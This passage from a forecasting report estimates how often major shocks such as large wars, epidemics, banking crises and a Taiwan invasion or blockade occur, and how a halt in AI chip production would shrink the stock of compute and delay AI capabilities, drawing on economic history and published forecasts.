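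Rates can also change permanently. Nuclear weapons may have made great-power war less likely since 1945, and AI progress may raise some rates. Naik reports in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026) that Citigroup warns against "rear-view mirror" models built on historical data. One of the bank's risk managers argues that a trade blockade changes the whole distribution of outcomes and is not just an unusually large draw from the old one.

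The consulting firm Verisk Maplecroft uses current political and economic conditions, rather than long-run rates, to estimate each country's chance of war in the next twelve months. The firm trained its index on data from 1995 to 2022. When it later tested the index on conditions in early January 2026, the index gave Iran a 66 percent chance of war, and the war began at the end of February. This is encouraging, but Verisk published the index only after the war had started, and one success doesn't show how many peaceful countries would have had similar scores. The index also covers only a year, so a forecast for the 2030s still has to rely on long-run rates.

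### The chance of a conflict over Taiwan

The dispute that matters most for AI is over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Historical rates for war in general can't show how dangerous this dispute is, and there has been no invasion to count, so estimates of the risk come from forecasters, betting markets, officials and regional experts.

Forecasting questions about a Chinese attack on Taiwan cover different events. Polymarket counts any Chinese offensive to take control of inhabited Taiwanese territory, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page that tracks the market. An attempt to seize a small inhabited outlying island would therefore count, even if it never threatened TSMC. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on a full-scale invasion (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following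 years?*) and a full-scale blockade (Metaculus, 2023, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan*). Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a play-money market, follows the Metaculus result. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covers an invasion, blockade or attack, but only if it targets the main island and happens within six months.

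| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | May 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| casens (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Start of 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Orrery (Polymarket) | July 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | End of 2027 | 13% | 10% |
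| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion | Start of 2030 | 32% | 11% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Start of 2030 | 40% | 12% |

The definitions explain only part of the gap. RAND's forecasters gave the lowest rate for one of the broadest questions, perhaps because they were looking only six months ahead and saw no preparations for an attack. RAND has since closed the project, so it will not update this figure. The blockade forecast comes from only 90 people, compared with 886 for the Metaculus invasion question. Market prices for unlikely events can also be slightly too high, because betting against an invasion ties up money until the deadline for a small gain.

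Metaculus forecasts have also moved a lot. The forecast chance of invasion by the start of 2028 fell from 20 percent in about July 2025 to 10 percent by November. The July forecasts also gave a 30 percent chance by 2030 and 41 percent by 2035. Together, the July figures correspond to a rate of 9 percent a year until 2028, 7 percent for the next two years and about 3 percent after that.

Current and former American officials now expect the opposite pattern, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan increasingly unlikely before 2028 and the risk higher afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from October 1. Their main reasons are that an anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations and that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They think China may increasingly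 look to force if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth consecutive term. The often-cited date of 2027 is when Xi Jinping wants the military to be ready, not a date for an invasion.

The report agrees with the annual threat assessment that American intelligence agencies published in March 2026. According to The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?*, the assessment found that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027." Yang reports for CNN that the agencies think Beijing sees an amphibious assault as extremely difficult and likely to fail, especially if the United States intervenes.

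Outside experts disagree about what the purge of Chinese generals means. In a March brief, ICDS (2026), an Estonian research center, considers an attack unlikely while only two men run the military commission. But it also says Xi may have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible. In that case, the purge would be a warning sign.

Both high and low estimates may reflect the interests of the people making them. Stimson Center (2025) argues that many American politicians and defense leaders treat an invasion as certain mainly because they need a threat to justify military budgets. The Week cites a concern in *The Economist* that politicized intelligence agencies might have a reason to play down the danger.

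Experts seem to agree more about the form a conflict over Taiwan would take. A Swedish Institute of International Affairs review of published scenarios found that some kind of blockade was the most likely use of force, and that it would invite an American military response. A forecast that includes only a full-scale invasion would therefore leave out the more likely way for Taiwan's chip exports to stop.

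The historical rate of great-power war provides a rough check on these numbers. If the chance of an invasion is 3 percent a year and the United States would join the war half the time, the annual chance of war between America and China over Taiwan alone is 1.5 percent, which is already above the 1.2 percent for all great powers since 1945. An invasion rate of 10 percent would imply 5 percent a year, about four times the historical figure. The comparison is a reason to prefer the lower forecasts, although the present may well be more dangerous than most of the past 80 years.

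### Rates to use in a forecast

The figures for Taiwan and for AI investment in the table below are judgments. The invasion estimate of 2 percent in 2027 and 3 percent a year from 2028 reflects both the officials' timing and the historical check. The blockade estimate of 5 percent a year is roughly the geometric mean of RAND's 2 percent and Metaculus's 12 percent. The estimate for a crash in AI investment, 7 percent a year, is roughly the geometric mean of the 2 percent derived from banking crises and the 28 percent implied by Polymarket. This crash estimate should apply only while the investment boom lasts.

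For a country in the business red zone, the table uses the observed risk for the first three years and the average rate after that. Many of the rows overlap, so adding them all together would count some events more than once. For example, an invasion of Taiwan would probably also be a large war, and might begin with a blockade.

| Shock | Rate per year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
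| Large war anywhere (at least 26,625 battle deaths), full record | 13% | 12% | 48% | 73% |
| Large war anywhere, rate since 1940 | 8% | 8% | 32% | 54% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3% | 6% |
| War between great powers, counting Korea | 1.2% (0.03–7%) | 1.2% | 6% | 12% |
| Epidemic with Covid-19's intensity | 1.7% (0.5–5%) | 1.7% | 8% | 16% |
| Epidemic with the intensity of the 1918 influenza | 0.25% (up to 0.8%) | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
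| Banking crisis in one country | 4% (2.6–5%) | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| Banking crisis in a country in the business red zone | About 20% for three years, then 4% | 13% | 49% | 59% |
| Crash in AI investment | 7% (2–28%) | 7% | 30% | 50% |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan, from January 2027 | 2% in 2027, then 3% (1–10%) | 2% | 13% | 25% |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan | 5% (2–12%) | 5% | 22% | 39% |

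## Whether past wars and crises sped up or slowed down technology

Once forecasters have estimated the probability of a shock, they need to decide whether it would delay or hasten AI, and whether the effect would last. Economic historians have studied both questions for earlier technologies, mostly with American data from the two world wars and the Great Depression. They measure technology by patents, scientific papers or total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined index of the labor and capital that produce it. The choice of measure matters a lot because during the Second World War, American laboratories made rapid progress on radar and penicillin while factories probably became less efficient.

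### Wartime research

In June 1940 President Roosevelt set up an eight-person committee to put civilian scientists to work on military technology. A year later it became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that the office spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, mostly with universities and companies. Its yearly spending grew from $6 million to $168 million in four years. The results included better radar, new malaria treatments and early work on atomic fission.

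Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *Crisis Innovation* that the regions most involved in wartime research, including the areas around Boston and Silicon Valley, produced more inventions, new companies and jobs for decades afterwards. The growth doesn't seem to depend on how much federal money a region received after the war, which suggests that inventors and companies attracted others. However, comparing regions can't show how much the war raised invention in the whole country, because some of the people who moved to Boston would have invented something elsewhere.

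The office mostly had to work with existing basic science. James Conant, a chemist who helped run it, wrote that further advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended." A crash program in AI might likewise scale up methods that already work while postponing the search for new ones.

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan traced the history of six technologies, including aircraft, nuclear power, computers and the internet, and argued that commercial versions would have come much later without military buyers. But Ruttan chose technologies that had succeeded, so his comparison leaves out failed military projects. Much of the buying was also spread over decades of the Cold War, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of a sudden shock.

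Government research funding can also attract private funding. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. This ratio can't hold for AI, where private spending is much larger than government spending. If the state paid for 1 percent of AI research, a 10 percent increase would be 0.1 percent of the total, and it is hard to see how that could attract about fifty times as much private money.

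### American factories in the Second World War

Many economists have believed that building ships and aircraft in huge numbers taught American industry to produce more efficiently. The hours of work needed to build a Victory cargo ship, for example, fell by half in ten months. But the economic historian Alexander Field argues that productivity in manufacturing as a whole declined.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, then partly recovered. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) compares 1941 with 1948, because the economy was close to peacetime conditions in both years, and finds that productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period. It had grown by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941.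 Manufacturing productivity in 1948 was therefore about 9 percent below its 1941 level and about 27 percent below where the earlier growth rate would have taken it.

Field thinks the main cause was that factories had to switch suddenly to products they had little experience making. They got better at making each product, but they stopped making most of them when the war ended, so much of what they had learned was no longer useful. Shortages made things worse. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, notes that Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off 97 percent of the United States' supply of natural rubber. Factories often had to stop and wait for materials or parts, and many hoarded what they could get.

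These estimates depend on prices that are hard to interpret. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24 but flew farther and carried more, and there was no ordinary market to show whether it was worth three times as much. Wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem, though Field says that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. Field also cites a study of the American defense buildups of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan eras that supports the same conclusion. It found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each increase in defense spending.

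Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts the decline but thinks the war may have made engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. His evidence includes the patent record of his father, a rubber chemist, who filed an average of 0.5 successful applications a year during the war and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff concedes that the growth of his father's company probably explains most of the increase.

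Lower productivity in wartime wouldn't necessarily mean fewer AI chips. The United States built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, even though its factories were using labor and capital less efficiently. A government could likewise get more AI chips by spending enormous sums on them, if the factories and materials were available.

### Invention during the Great Depression

Productivity grew quickly during the Depression even though millions of people were out of work. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, puts productivity growth in the private economy outside farming at 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. It had been 2.0 percent in the 1920s, and it fell to 1.3 percent between 1941 and 1948. In an interview with History News Network, Field said the economy produced almost 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no increase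 in hours worked or private capital.

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) disputes that productivity growth from 1929 to 1941 was a record. After adjusting more fully for workers' rising education, it puts growth in those years at 1.86 percent a year, slightly below the 1.98 percent of 1948 to 1960 but well above the paper's average of 1.3 percent for 1899 to 1941.

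Field gives three main reasons for the growth. Factories finished replacing shafts and belts with small electric motors, governments built roads and dams, and companies hired more researchers. Industrial research staff grew from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. The Depression probably didn't cause much of this. Electrification was well under way in the 1920s, and the research laboratories might have grown even faster in a healthy economy. It's safer to conclude that a severe financial crisis didn't stop technical progress when large companies kept paying for research.

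Independent inventors did much worse during the Depression. They had produced about 70 percent of American patents in the 1920s. In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022) compared counties within the same state, using bank suspensions to measure how badly the crisis had hit each one. Independent patenting fell 13 percent more in the harder-hit areas and stayed lower for 70 years. Patenting by large firms rose in those areas relative to others, partly because the firms hired young inventors who could no longer work alone.

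The total loss may have been small. The lost patents were mostly of lower quality, and an earlier version of the paper, *Crisis Innovation* by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, found no observable change in the number of later citations. But a comparison of counties can't detect a loss they all shared. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* notes that firms' patents also declined nationally, though less and for a shorter time. A financial crisis could therefore move AI research from small companies to large ones without much changing when AI milestones are reached.

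### Losing colleagues, equipment and access to research

The First World War divided the scientific world into two camps. Journals arrived late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that citations to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of research from home. Citations to the opposing camp's prewar research didn't fall in this way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

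Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had relied on the enemy camp's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, who had depended heavily on enemy research, published about 30 percent fewer papers than American biologists after 1914, relative to prewar output. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. Scientists who had depended on research from allied countries had no statistically significant loss.

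A war can also remove scientists. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists lowered its research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment temporarily lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations.

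Science in the 1930s needed much less equipment than AI does, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that bombed data centers matter less than lost researchers. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment produced substantially less research for a long time. AI chips are specialized equipment, and they increasingly do the work of researchers too, so losing them is like losing both equipment and researchers. Chips are easier to replace than an experienced physicist, but only while factories are producing them.

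### Whether losses are permanent

Economies often fail to make up what they lose in a crisis. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, give the following lasting losses for a sample of 190 countries:

- 5 percent of output after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country can't pay for its imports or foreign debts.
- 10 percent after a banking crisis.
- 15 percent after both at once.

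Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. Mueller (2012), in a paper also titled *Growth Dynamics*, showed that they had coded civil wars incorrectly. With the error corrected, the average civil war reduces output by 18 percent, more than any other type of crisis Cerra and Saxena studied.

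The United States' recovery from the Depression seems to contradict this. Output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but by about 1950 it was back near the path of roughly 2 percent growth a year that it had followed since the late nineteenth century. Both findings can be true, partly because the losses are averages and a country can do much better than average. The United States had kept its factories, engineers and most of its research, and the war put the unemployed back to work.

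Estimates of a crisis's effect also depend on how long afterward it is measured. In 1939, American output per person was still close to its 1929 level, roughly a fifth below its earlier trend, and anyone using data only up to that year would have concluded that the loss was permanent.

In both cases, growth eventually returned to roughly its old rate, so these are level losses. Such losses matter much less in a fast-growing technology. An economy that grows 2 percent a year needs about five years to make up a 10 percent loss. If effective compute doubles every year, making up a 10 percent loss takes about eight weeks. But the percentage losses may differ, since a banking crisis that lowers national output by 10 percent could cut spending on AI by half.

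### Computing in 1973, 2001 and 2008

Computing is a closer comparison for AI than bombers or biochemistry. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its 8086 had 29,000 in 1978. The Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, the Core 2 Duo had 291 million in 2006, and a six-core chip had 1.17 billion in 2010. The count doubled roughly every two years in each interval, including those that spanned the 1973 oil crisis, the 2001 crash and the 2008 financial crisis.

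Price trends are harder to interpret. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argue that a change in how Intel set its list prices distorted the official American price index for microprocessors, which barely fell in the years after 2008 and so appeared to show a slowdown. Their own index, which adjusts for performance, fell by around 40 percent a year. Growth in processor clock speeds did slow around 2004, between the two crashes, but the cause was heat.

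The clearest change in the long-run trend was an acceleration. William Nordhaus found in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computing began to improve much faster around the Second World War, when armies were paying for some of the first electronic computers.

The crises of 1973, 2001 and 2008 show that demand for chips can collapse without slowing their improvement. In 2001, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third while engineers continued to shrink transistors on schedule. A similar crash today could leave AI companies with far fewer chips than planned, even if each new chip were as good as expected. These crises don't show what a production halt would do, because they left chip factories standing.

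### What decides the direction

The cases differ in whether the state paid for the technology, whether key inputs remained available and whether researchers could still share their work.

| Case | State funding | Key inputs | Sharing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military research, 1940–45 | Rose steeply | Mostly available | Open with Britain, restricted at home | Faster applied work, slower basic science |
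| US manufacturing, 1941–45 | Rose steeply | Rubber, oil and labor ran short | Not the main problem | More output, lower productivity |
| US industry, 1929–41 | Mostly for infrastructure | Large firms kept their researchers | No new barriers | Fast progress |
| Independent US inventors in the 1930s | Little | Local finance dried up | No new barriers | Long decline |
| Fields reliant on enemy research after 1914 | Went to war work | Most scientists survived | Largely stopped | Slower |
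| German science after the dismissals | State expelled scientists | Skilled people left | Colleagues lost | Lasting decline |

State funding doesn't determine whether a war or crisis speeds up or slows down technology, because American manufacturing received vast sums and still became less productive. Access to inputs seems more important, since each slowdown involved the loss of something that people couldn't quickly replace, whether rubber, credit, colleagues or foreign journals. This pattern is somewhat suspect, because a historian looking back at a slowdown can nearly always find something that was missing.

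Governments consider AI important for defense and have working methods to build on, as they did with radar during the war. But AI already attracts so much private money that extra state funding would probably add less than it did for radar in 1940. The supply of AI chips looks more like the wartime supply of rubber, because production is concentrated in a place that an enemy could cut off. The United States eventually made synthetic rubber on a large scale, using a material that German chemists had developed in the 1920s. Replacing TSMC would be harder, because a rival needs working factories as well as the right design.

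Secrecy could also slow AI research. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep many applications secret, and at the peak these orders covered more than half of patents in fields such as radar and cryptography. Gross and Sampat report that the orders drove companies that weren't government suppliers out of the affected fields and made it harder to build on earlier inventions. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so they might lose less from such orders than academic researchers and smaller companies would.

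A war may also disrupt AI development sooner than it speeds it up. The United States lost its rubber supply within months of entering World War II, but its economic mobilization didn't peak until November 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor. If takeoff lasts only a year, a war that starts during it could do most of its damage before a crash program produced much. A war that started several years before takeoff would leave the program more time to make up for the damage.

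These lessons come from a handful of events, and most of the evidence is from the United States, which won both world wars and whose mainland factories escaped bombing. The technologies also developed over decades, while AI systems now improve noticeably within months. Whether these events sped up or slowed down technology is therefore a better guide to AI than how long the effects lasted. In a simulation, a forecaster could have each war cause an immediate delay, based on the inputs it removes, and add a later speedup only in runs where the government still has enough chips.

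## What happens to the stock of AI chips when production stops

When factories stop making AI chips, the installed stock (the total computing power of all AI chips in use) at first stays about the same size instead of growing. The stock now more than doubles every year, so a one-year halt would leave the world with less than half the AI computing power it would otherwise have had.

### A simple model of the stock

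The hardware equation from *GATE* needs only one change, with yearly additions of new chips, N, in place of investment:

dQ/dt = N − d × Q

Here Q is the installed stock, and d is the retirement rate, the share that breaks down or goes out of use each year. If additions grow steadily at a rate g, the stock grows at the same rate, so dQ/dt equals g × Q and

Q = N / (g + d)

Epoch AI estimates that additions to the stock grow 2.5-fold a year, which is a continuous growth rate of g = ln 2.5 = 0.916. If chips are retired at a continuous yearly rate d, the share of the stock less than a year old is 1 − exp(−(g + d)), or 60 percent with no retirement.

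The data are roughly consistent with this. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database are in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About two thirds of the stock was therefore less than a year old.

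During a halt of T years, the stock shrinks by a factor of exp(d × T), while without the halt it would have grown by a factor of exp(g × T). The halt therefore leaves the stock smaller than it would have been by a factor of exp((g + d) × T).

| Length of halt | How many times smaller the stock is, no retirement | With d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 3.1 |
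| 2 years | 6.3 | 9.3 |

For example, a one-year halt that began at the end of 2025 would have left 20 million H100-equivalents a year later instead of 50 million. With a retirement rate of 0.2, about 16 million would have remained.

These results depend heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth in the stock falls to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, as Europe 2031 projects, a one-year halt then would leave the stock only 1.25 times smaller than it would have been without the halt, or about 1.5 times smaller with d = 0.2. In the latter case, retirement would cause almost half of the shortfall.

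The effect of a halt also depends on how computing capacity is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. If that faster growth would otherwise have continued, the world could run less than a quarter as many agents after a one-year halt as it could have without one.

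### How production restarts

A halt's lasting effect depends on how much the factories produce when they restart. Suppose production stops for a year, then resumes at its old level and grows at its old rate. If no chips are retired, the stock then stays exactly one year behind its original path, which is a level loss.

If output instead resumes where it would have been without the halt, the world lacks only the chips from the missing year. If the stock was 1 when the halt began, it would have reached 6.25 two years later without the halt. The missing year accounts for 1.5 of that, so a year after production restarts, the stock is 24 percent short and about 0.3 years behind its original path. After another year, it is only about six weeks behind.

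| Output when production restarts | Shortfall one year later | Lag one year later | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the old trend | 24% | 0.3 years | None |
| 30% above the old level | 53% | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| At the old level | 60% | 1 year | 1 year |
| At half the old level | 72% | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

Resuming on the old trend is optimistic, because companies would have to keep building factories and buying equipment during a year in which they had few chips to sell. Resuming at the old level seems more natural if the factories stood idle, though engineers could still improve their designs during the halt. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 30 percent a year, so the second row shows what happens if that progress continues and production spending resumes at its old level. The last row fits a halt that destroys some of the factories,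 as a war over Taiwan might.

A retirement rate of 0.2 barely changes these results. If output resumes on the old trend, the shortfall a year later is 22 percent rather than 24 percent, because some of the missing chips would have been retired by then.

### How often chips break

AI chips interrupt computing jobs far more often than they break for good. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) gives the example of Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and chip memory stopped the job 220 times in 54 days, or about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. Many of the chips only needed a restart, so the 9 percent failure rate that people often quote from this example overstates how many broke for good.

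Zeoli also reports that the operators of Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois, replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82 percent of its H100s per year. But they replaced only six cards in total, and the H100 rate implies that two of those were H100s. With so few replacements, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 percent.

A chip can also be temporarily out of use without needing replacement. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's servers were available 99.5 percent of the time. They estimated that, to cover for failures, a large system would need 5 to 20 percent more chips than its work required. The replacement rate might therefore understate how much useful computing an operator without spare chips would lose.

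Some older chips failed at higher rates. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes nearly seven years of data on 19,319 chips from Titan, an American supercomputer. About 22 percent had a serious failure, which works out to at least 3 or 4 percent a year.

A halt could raise the retirement rate by cutting off spare parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of these failures need repair by the vendor. If no repairs were possible, those rates would remove 22 to 46 percent of the hardware in a year. The actual loss would be lower, because technicians can fix some machines themselves and take parts from others. Restarting also resolves some failures. *Leto* (2026) cites a figure of 23 percent for restarts on the same hardware at ByteDance, and 73 percent for restarts in a smaller study.

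### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies also estimate how long their chips will last, because they spread the purchase cost over that period. Most large cloud companies use about six years, according to theCUBE Research. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta, according to Hudson Labs, raised its estimate for most servers to 5.5 years. The two companies buy similar hardware, so these estimates involve a lot of judgment.

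The investor Michael Burry thinks the chips' useful life is really two or three years. National Law Review reports his estimate that shorter lives would reduce the companies' earnings by more than $176 billion over three years. It also reports Nvidia's reply that customers choose four to six years based on how they actually use the chips. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment was worthwhile.

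Whether a chip was a worthwhile investment hardly matters for a forecast of the stock. According to Fortune (2026), a chip is economically obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. But a company can't get the purchase price back by switching the chip off, so it makes sense to keep the chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate, unless the company needs the space and electricity for a better chip.

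During a halt, few better chips would arrive to replace the old ones, and the old ones would earn more. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30 percent that year as supply tightened. Even in ordinary times, cloud companies keep some chips for much longer than six years. Zeoli notes that Google retired its last P100s nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, although the chips still worked.

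If every chip lasts exactly five years, only those already more than four years old retire in the first year of a halt. They make up less than 2 percent of the stock because it has grown so quickly. Converting a five-year life into an annual retirement rate of 20 percent gives a figure that is too high for a short halt, because it assumes that new chips retire as often as old ones.

| Assumption about retirement | Stock lost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
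|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Every chip lasts 5 years | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Every chip lasts 3 years | 10% | 36% | 100% |
| 20% a year | 18% | 33% | 45% |

The dispute over accounting lives therefore matters little for a six-month halt but a great deal for a three-year one. Epoch AI found that the assumed life also matters little under ordinary growth. In an older model of Nvidia's chips, changing the average life from three years to nine raised the estimated stock by only about a third.

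A central retirement rate of 5 percent seems reasonable for a halt of about a year. It is higher than the replacement rates at Delta, to allow for missing spare parts, and it leaves the stock 2.6 times smaller after a year. The 20 percent rate is better used as a pessimistic case.

### Chips on their way to data centers

The stock would keep growing at first after production stopped, because many chips would still be on their way to data centers. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. Packaging, which joins the dies to memory, happens about 8 weeks before shipment. If only die production stopped, shipments could continue for about four months. If packaging stopped too, they could continue for about two months, if the finished chips could leave the country.

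Customers then need time to install the chips. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. If deliveries stopped at that point, installing the rest would raise the computing power in use by a quarter to two thirds. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months in May 2025 to a few weeks by the end of the year, so the backlog of uninstalled chips may now be smaller.

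Most of these chips delay the shortage without making it smaller. If die production stops for a year, no new chips enter service for a year, but that gap starts and ends up to seven months later because the production line has to refill. The delay could still matter a lot for a takeoff forecast, since a milestone due four months after the halt began might arrive before the shortage.

Chips waiting for buildings or electricity are a better buffer, because construction can continue while chip production is halted. If the wait fell from six months to three and stayed there, the stock of working chips would rise by about 26 percent, equal to three months of growth.

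Warehouses hold few finished chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, puts TSMC's finished goods at about two and a half days of shipments and Nvidia's inventory at about a month's worth.

A partial loss of production might not reduce the supply of AI chips. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. If half of all logic production disappeared, these companies could in principle outbid phone and computer makers for the rest. They couldn't make up for a loss of advanced packaging this way, because almost no one else uses it.

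### Moving chips to research

AI companies could also protect their research by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading laboratories were using in December 2025. The last column of the table below compares this estimate with a working stock of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of working stock |
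|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five laboratories together used about 38 percent of the world's working AI chips, or about half if only 12 million chips were running. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research, including training new models, and serving users. Its research used about 5 percent of the world's working chips. If the other four laboratories split their computing the same way, research at all five used about a fifth to a quarter.

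These shares have probably risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, both faster than the world's total computing capacity is growing.

A laboratory that uses half its chips for research and the other half to serve users could double its research computing by no longer serving users. That would make up for about nine months of lost growth. Moving only half of the serving chips to research would raise research computing by 50 percent and make up for about five months. Chips used to serve users are also well suited to running AI researchers.

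But serving users brings in the money that pays for the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, and rents would probably rise if chip production stopped. A company with rich investors or government support could give up more of this revenue than one without.

Laboratories could also rent chips from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Such deals don't increase the world's stock, but they could keep the leading laboratory on schedule while leaving others with fewer chips. Laboratories would have less room for either move if they had already shifted most of their chips to research, as they might during takeoff.

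Suppose a laboratory faces a one-year halt in chip production, moves half of its serving chips to research and rents a quarter more chips from other companies. Its research computing rises to 1.9 times its starting level. If its research computing would otherwise have risen to 2.5 times that level, in line with the world's stock, the laboratory ends the year 25 percent short, or about four months behind. If it would have grown fourfold, the laboratory ends the year 53 percent short, or more than six months behind. The laboratory can't repeat these moves, so a second year without new chips would put it a full year further behind.

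## From lost computing power to delayed AI capabilities

A laboratory that is six months behind in computing power may be less than six months behind in what its AI can do. It needs more chips for larger training runs, but it can develop better software on the chips it already has. The capability delay therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from software, and on whether a chip shortage also slows software research.

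### When computing power sets the pace

One way to measure the delay is with time horizons, a metric of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks, times skilled people on most of them, and fits a curve showing how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

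In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker link this horizon to computing power with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1 − β)

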